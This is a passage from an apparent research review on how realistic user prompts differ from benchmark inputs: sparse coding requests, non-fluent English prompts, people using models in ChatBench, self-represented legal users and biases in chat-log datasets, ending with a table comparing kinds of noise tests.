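| Anything else | 26.9% | 47.8% |

The gap was even wider for feature requests. Developers explained why they wanted the feature in 8.9 per cent of real requests, compared with 96.1 per cent of benchmark reports. About 87 per cent of real requests were casual in style and half contained a command, while 94 per cent of benchmark reports were formal and 89 per cent consisted mainly of statements.

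To measure how much this matters, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the text of 381 benchmark reports into the categories above and rewrite it in a casual, commanding style. This let them leave out any category without changing the task or the automated tests. Their realistic set contains only the problem, sometimes with minor context, in the proportions found in the log. The table gives the percentage of tasks that seven models solved, averaged over three runs.

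| Model | Original reports | Realistic requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 |

Scores dropped by 6.4 points on average, 9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, and the other six models stayed in the same order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.81. MiMo V2.5 Pro's new lead over Qwen3.7 Plus is half a point, less than the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may handle short requests better.

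Nearly all of the loss came from missing information. On four of the models, Kim and colleagues changed only the style of the requests and kept every detail. Success on bug fixes did not change on average, and success on new features fell by 1.8 points, with no statistically significant change for any model. Removing the reproduction steps, environment details and minor context from bug reports together lowered success by another 1.8 points. Removing the description of the expected behavior lowered it by 8.0 points. A robustness test that changed only the wording would therefore have found almost no loss, although realistic requests clearly made these models less successful.

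Some of the loss may come from missing information rather than from the models. A report that leaves out what should happen may allow several reasonable fixes, but the automated tests accept only the behaviour described in the original report. Having programmers attempt the short versions would show how often the missing details made a task impossible. The realistic set also omits the 12 per cent of requests that gave more information. If models lost nothing on those, the weighted loss would be 0.88 × 6.4, or about 5.6 points.

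Each model in the experiment received one message and then worked alone, whereas developers can correct an agent. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues logged, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. A developer who uses a second message to say what should have happened supplies the missing detail, so the single-message scores probably understate what people eventually achieve.

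Giving a model details late may not work as well as giving them at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a simulated user revealed a request in two to eight parts. Two older models became much less reliable as soon as the request took two messages.

### Real prompts at different levels of fluency

People also ask chat assistants for help with writing, often in a second language. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took prompts from two public collections of chat logs and kept those that asked for help with tasks such as writing a message, editing a text or inventing a story. They had Qwen3-32B translate the Chinese prompts into English at set levels of fluency.

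The translator received a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) for each of five qualities: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Each Chinese prompt got ten translations with randomly mixed levels and four with the same level for all five qualities. At the lowest level, one prompt began "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". At the highest level, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

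Zhou and colleagues gave 5,000 of the 190,911 English versions to 34 open models, ranging from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 5, judging it against a fluent translation of the prompt, so models lost marks if they misread a clumsy version.

Less fluent prompts received worse replies. For each of the four prompt qualities analysed, a one-level increase was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the reply's score. If these effects add up, raising all four qualities from the lowest level to the highest would raise the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of only about 0.21 points.

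The effects varied by task. Grammar and mechanics mattered little for translation requests, and content and vocabulary mattered less for editing requests. In fiction, prompts with richer vocabulary got slightly worse replies.

The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies. In a separate analysis of three models, though, prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got replies that were weaker in the same respects. Someone who needs help organising an email may therefore get a less organised one back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the gap in quality than organisation and vocabulary do. Their own estimates make that doubtful, because mechanics and content affected the quality of replies more than vocabulary and grammar did.

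The lower levels may also have removed part of the request. The translator's instructions for the lowest content level were to produce vague ideas, and a vague request for an email is a different task from a detailed one. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the original meaning, so some had lost information.

The prompts are real ones that Chinese speakers wrote in Chinese, but a translation program produced the poor English. Someone writing in English as a second language might avoid a difficult sentence or ask for something simpler, which a translation program would not do. The designers also chose how many prompts to make at each fluency level, so their results can suggest how much low fluency reduces performance, but not how many users write at that level.

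### People using a model

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people using a model, which neither experiment did. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from the MMLU benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The researchers also ran each model 50 times on every question without a person involved.

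On the mathematics questions, people did better with GPT-4o than on their own, but worse than GPT-4o did alone. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, by 9 points when people used them, and by 5 points when people had tried the question themselves before using the model.

Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 per cent, and a wrong answer in 21 per cent. In 69 per cent of the conversations, the person's first question was not a close copy of the original. People often asked something related but different, or left out a necessary fact. Poor prompts therefore explain more of these failures than people ignoring correct answers.

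Only 34 per cent of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmarks, in which the person passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers and the person submits that answer. Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so this figure depends on its judgement.

People also sometimes did better than the model alone. Some conversations ended with the right answer even though the model alone had got the question right less than a tenth of the time. In nearly half of these, the person's prompts led the model to the right answer. With Llama, people did better than the model alone on 44 per cent of questions and worse on 39 per cent. People can therefore score higher with a model than the model scores alone on clean benchmark questions.

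Trained professionals can also score lower than the model alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, with half of the physicians given access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent for physicians with the model and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

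In a later, more encouraging trial from 2026, physicians made better diagnoses with a model than with conventional resources, though they still did not clearly beat the model alone (*AI Consilium*, 2026). The scores do not show whether physicians asked the wrong questions or discounted good answers, which a developer would need to know before choosing a remedy.

#### People without a lawyer

People without a lawyer have the most to gain from a legal assistant but may be the least able to give it a well-organised question. At least one side had no lawyer in 27 per cent of civil cases in United States federal courts between 2000 and 2019. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that existing legal benchmarks cannot show how well models would serve such people, because experts have already removed the irrelevant facts from the questions and put the rest in order, which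 is much of a lawyer's work. They therefore treat benchmark scores as an upper bound and performance on an unrepresented person's own account as a lower bound that nobody has measured.

Lou and Shin infer from two existing bodies of evidence that models will do worse for people without lawyers. In surveys, judges and court clerks reported that these litigants submit documents that are hard to read, omit important facts or bury them in a long story. Experiments outside law have found that models do worse with typos, missing information or long irrelevant passages. Lou and Shin add that better legal reasoning by models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, since lawyers can supply the well-formed questions that models handle best.

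Lou and Shin also ran a small test of three older OpenAI models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 family, on 100 multiple-choice law exam questions. They either put a typo in every second, third or fourth word or added sentences about beautiful scenery around or in the middle of the question. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. They present the results as a starting point for discussion and draw no firm conclusions from them.

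The typos are probably much heavier than most litigants would make. Even the lightest setting matches the 25 per cent rate of the *NoiseQA* program. One printed example is supposed to have one typo in every four words, but nearly half its words are wrong, and changing "estate" to "state" alters the meaning.

The scenery is closer to what the judges described, because the model has to find the relevant facts. The test doesn't remove any facts, though the judges also complained about omissions. The conversations in *ChatBench* support Lou and Shin's argument better than their own typos do, because people in those conversations left out information the model needed. The conversations also show why "upper bound" is too strong, since a conversation can improve on the model's first answer.

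### What chat logs leave out

Logs of real conversations seem like a natural source for the shares in the weighted sum. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for WildChat, the best-known public log, by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations recorded.

The way researchers obtain consent affects which requests they record, since people with something private to ask may stay away. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also notes that free access may instead have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. WildChat's users needed no account, so researchers know little about who they were, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out.

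*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users, and many of its later messages were templates that people had apparently sent using a program. The mix of tasks also differed. By the end of the periods studied, both in 2024, fact lookup made up 49.2 per cent of Copilot conversations and 16.6 per cent of WildChat's, while text generation made up 11.6 per cent of Copilot's and 55.3 per cent of WildChat's.

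Suppose users' typos lowered a system's score by one point on factual questions and six points on text generation. Together, these two tasks would lower the system's overall score by 1.2 points with Copilot's task shares and 3.5 points with WildChat's. Each figure would be right for its own users, but a developer who took WildChat as typical of a mainstream assistant would overestimate the loss from these tasks nearly threefold.

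The log of coding sessions also covers only developers who installed a recording tool and worked on public code. It contains many messages that no person typed. Kim and colleagues reviewed 1,589 requests recorded as coming from users and discarded 871. Language models had written 542 of these, mostly plans that a coding agent had drafted for itself, and other tools had inserted 273. The finding that 88 per cent of requests are sparse therefore applies to the requests people typed, and the plans that coding agents draft may well contain more detail.

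#### Missing outcomes

Conversation logs seldom show whether an answer helped the user. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found some kind of failure in 63 per cent of them. In 79 per cent of the failures the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12 per cent the problem was visible, and the rest were mixed. A developer who counted only complaints would therefore have missed most of the failures.

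Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the prompts to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent for the original replies to under 10 per cent, but most of the remaining failures would still have been invisible. A model produced these counts by judging the transcripts. Its most common label, for conversations that end abruptly, is particularly uncertain because people also stop writing when they have what they need.

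Whole sessions can be missing too. Baumann and colleagues used a model to rate how well each logged coding session had succeeded, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. Sessions that developers abandoned may never have reached the log. If a share *a* of all sessions were missing for this reason and scored zero, the true average would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*), or 58.6 if one session in five was missing.

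#### Rewording after a failure

When an assistant fails, some people rephrase the request and try again, so the log contains several messages for one task. Suppose 100 people each have one task, and 80 succeed with their first message while the other 20 succeed with their third. The log then contains 140 messages, 100 of which got a good answer.

| Way of counting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| By message | 71% |
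| By first attempt | 80% |
| By task, with rewording | 100% |

The 20 struggling people sent 60 of the 140 messages, or 43 per cent, so counting by message makes anything unusual about their writing look more common than it is. Counting by task gives the highest rate but does not show their extra effort. If those 20 people had given up after one failure, the log would contain 100 messages and all three rates would be 80 per cent.

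People who get poor answers may also stop using the system, and their requests then disappear from later logs. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's most active users completed more of their tasks than occasional users, and already behaved differently in their early conversations. A log that counts messages therefore gives the most weight to the people the assistant works best for. The completion figures are rough because a model assigned the labels and two human annotators often disagreed about the same conversations.

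### What each kind of test can establish

The table compares noise tests by which part of the weighted sum each can supply. The comparison assumes that researchers did not deliberately choose items that systems had failed on before, because doing so inflates the performance drop in any kind of test.

| Kind of test | Example | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-generated noise | The typos of Lou and Shin | Whether a particular change can make a system fail, and how the loss grows with the noise rate | How often users make that change |
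| Statistics-based noise | KaziText | The approximate loss for the group of writers whose errors supplied the statistics | The loss for other groups, or from kinds of error that the statistics leave out |
| Injected human errors | Misspellings from Wikipedia inserted into other sentences | Whether a system recognises misspellings that people have made | The loss when people make those errors at their usual rate and in their own sentences |
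| Rewriting by a language model | The coding requests of Kim and colleagues and the translations of Zhou and colleagues | The effect of missing details or lower fluency on the same task, if people confirm that it is still the same task | Whether users write like the model |
| Annotator-made noise | The retyped questions in *NoiseQA* | The loss from slips that people make while copying, with the correct answer known | The loss from users' own wording and from words they cannot spell |
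| Normalised found text | The Reddit posts in RoCS-MT | How much of the loss on real messages disappears when a person rewrites them in standard form | The loss on messages whose meaning the normaliser had to guess, or how common such messages are if researchers picked them |
| Unpaired found text | MTNT and WildChat | How often each kind of request occurs among the users sampled, if the sample is random, and the system's score on it if someone supplies correct answers | How much of a low score comes from noise, and how much from the topic or the difficulty of the task |
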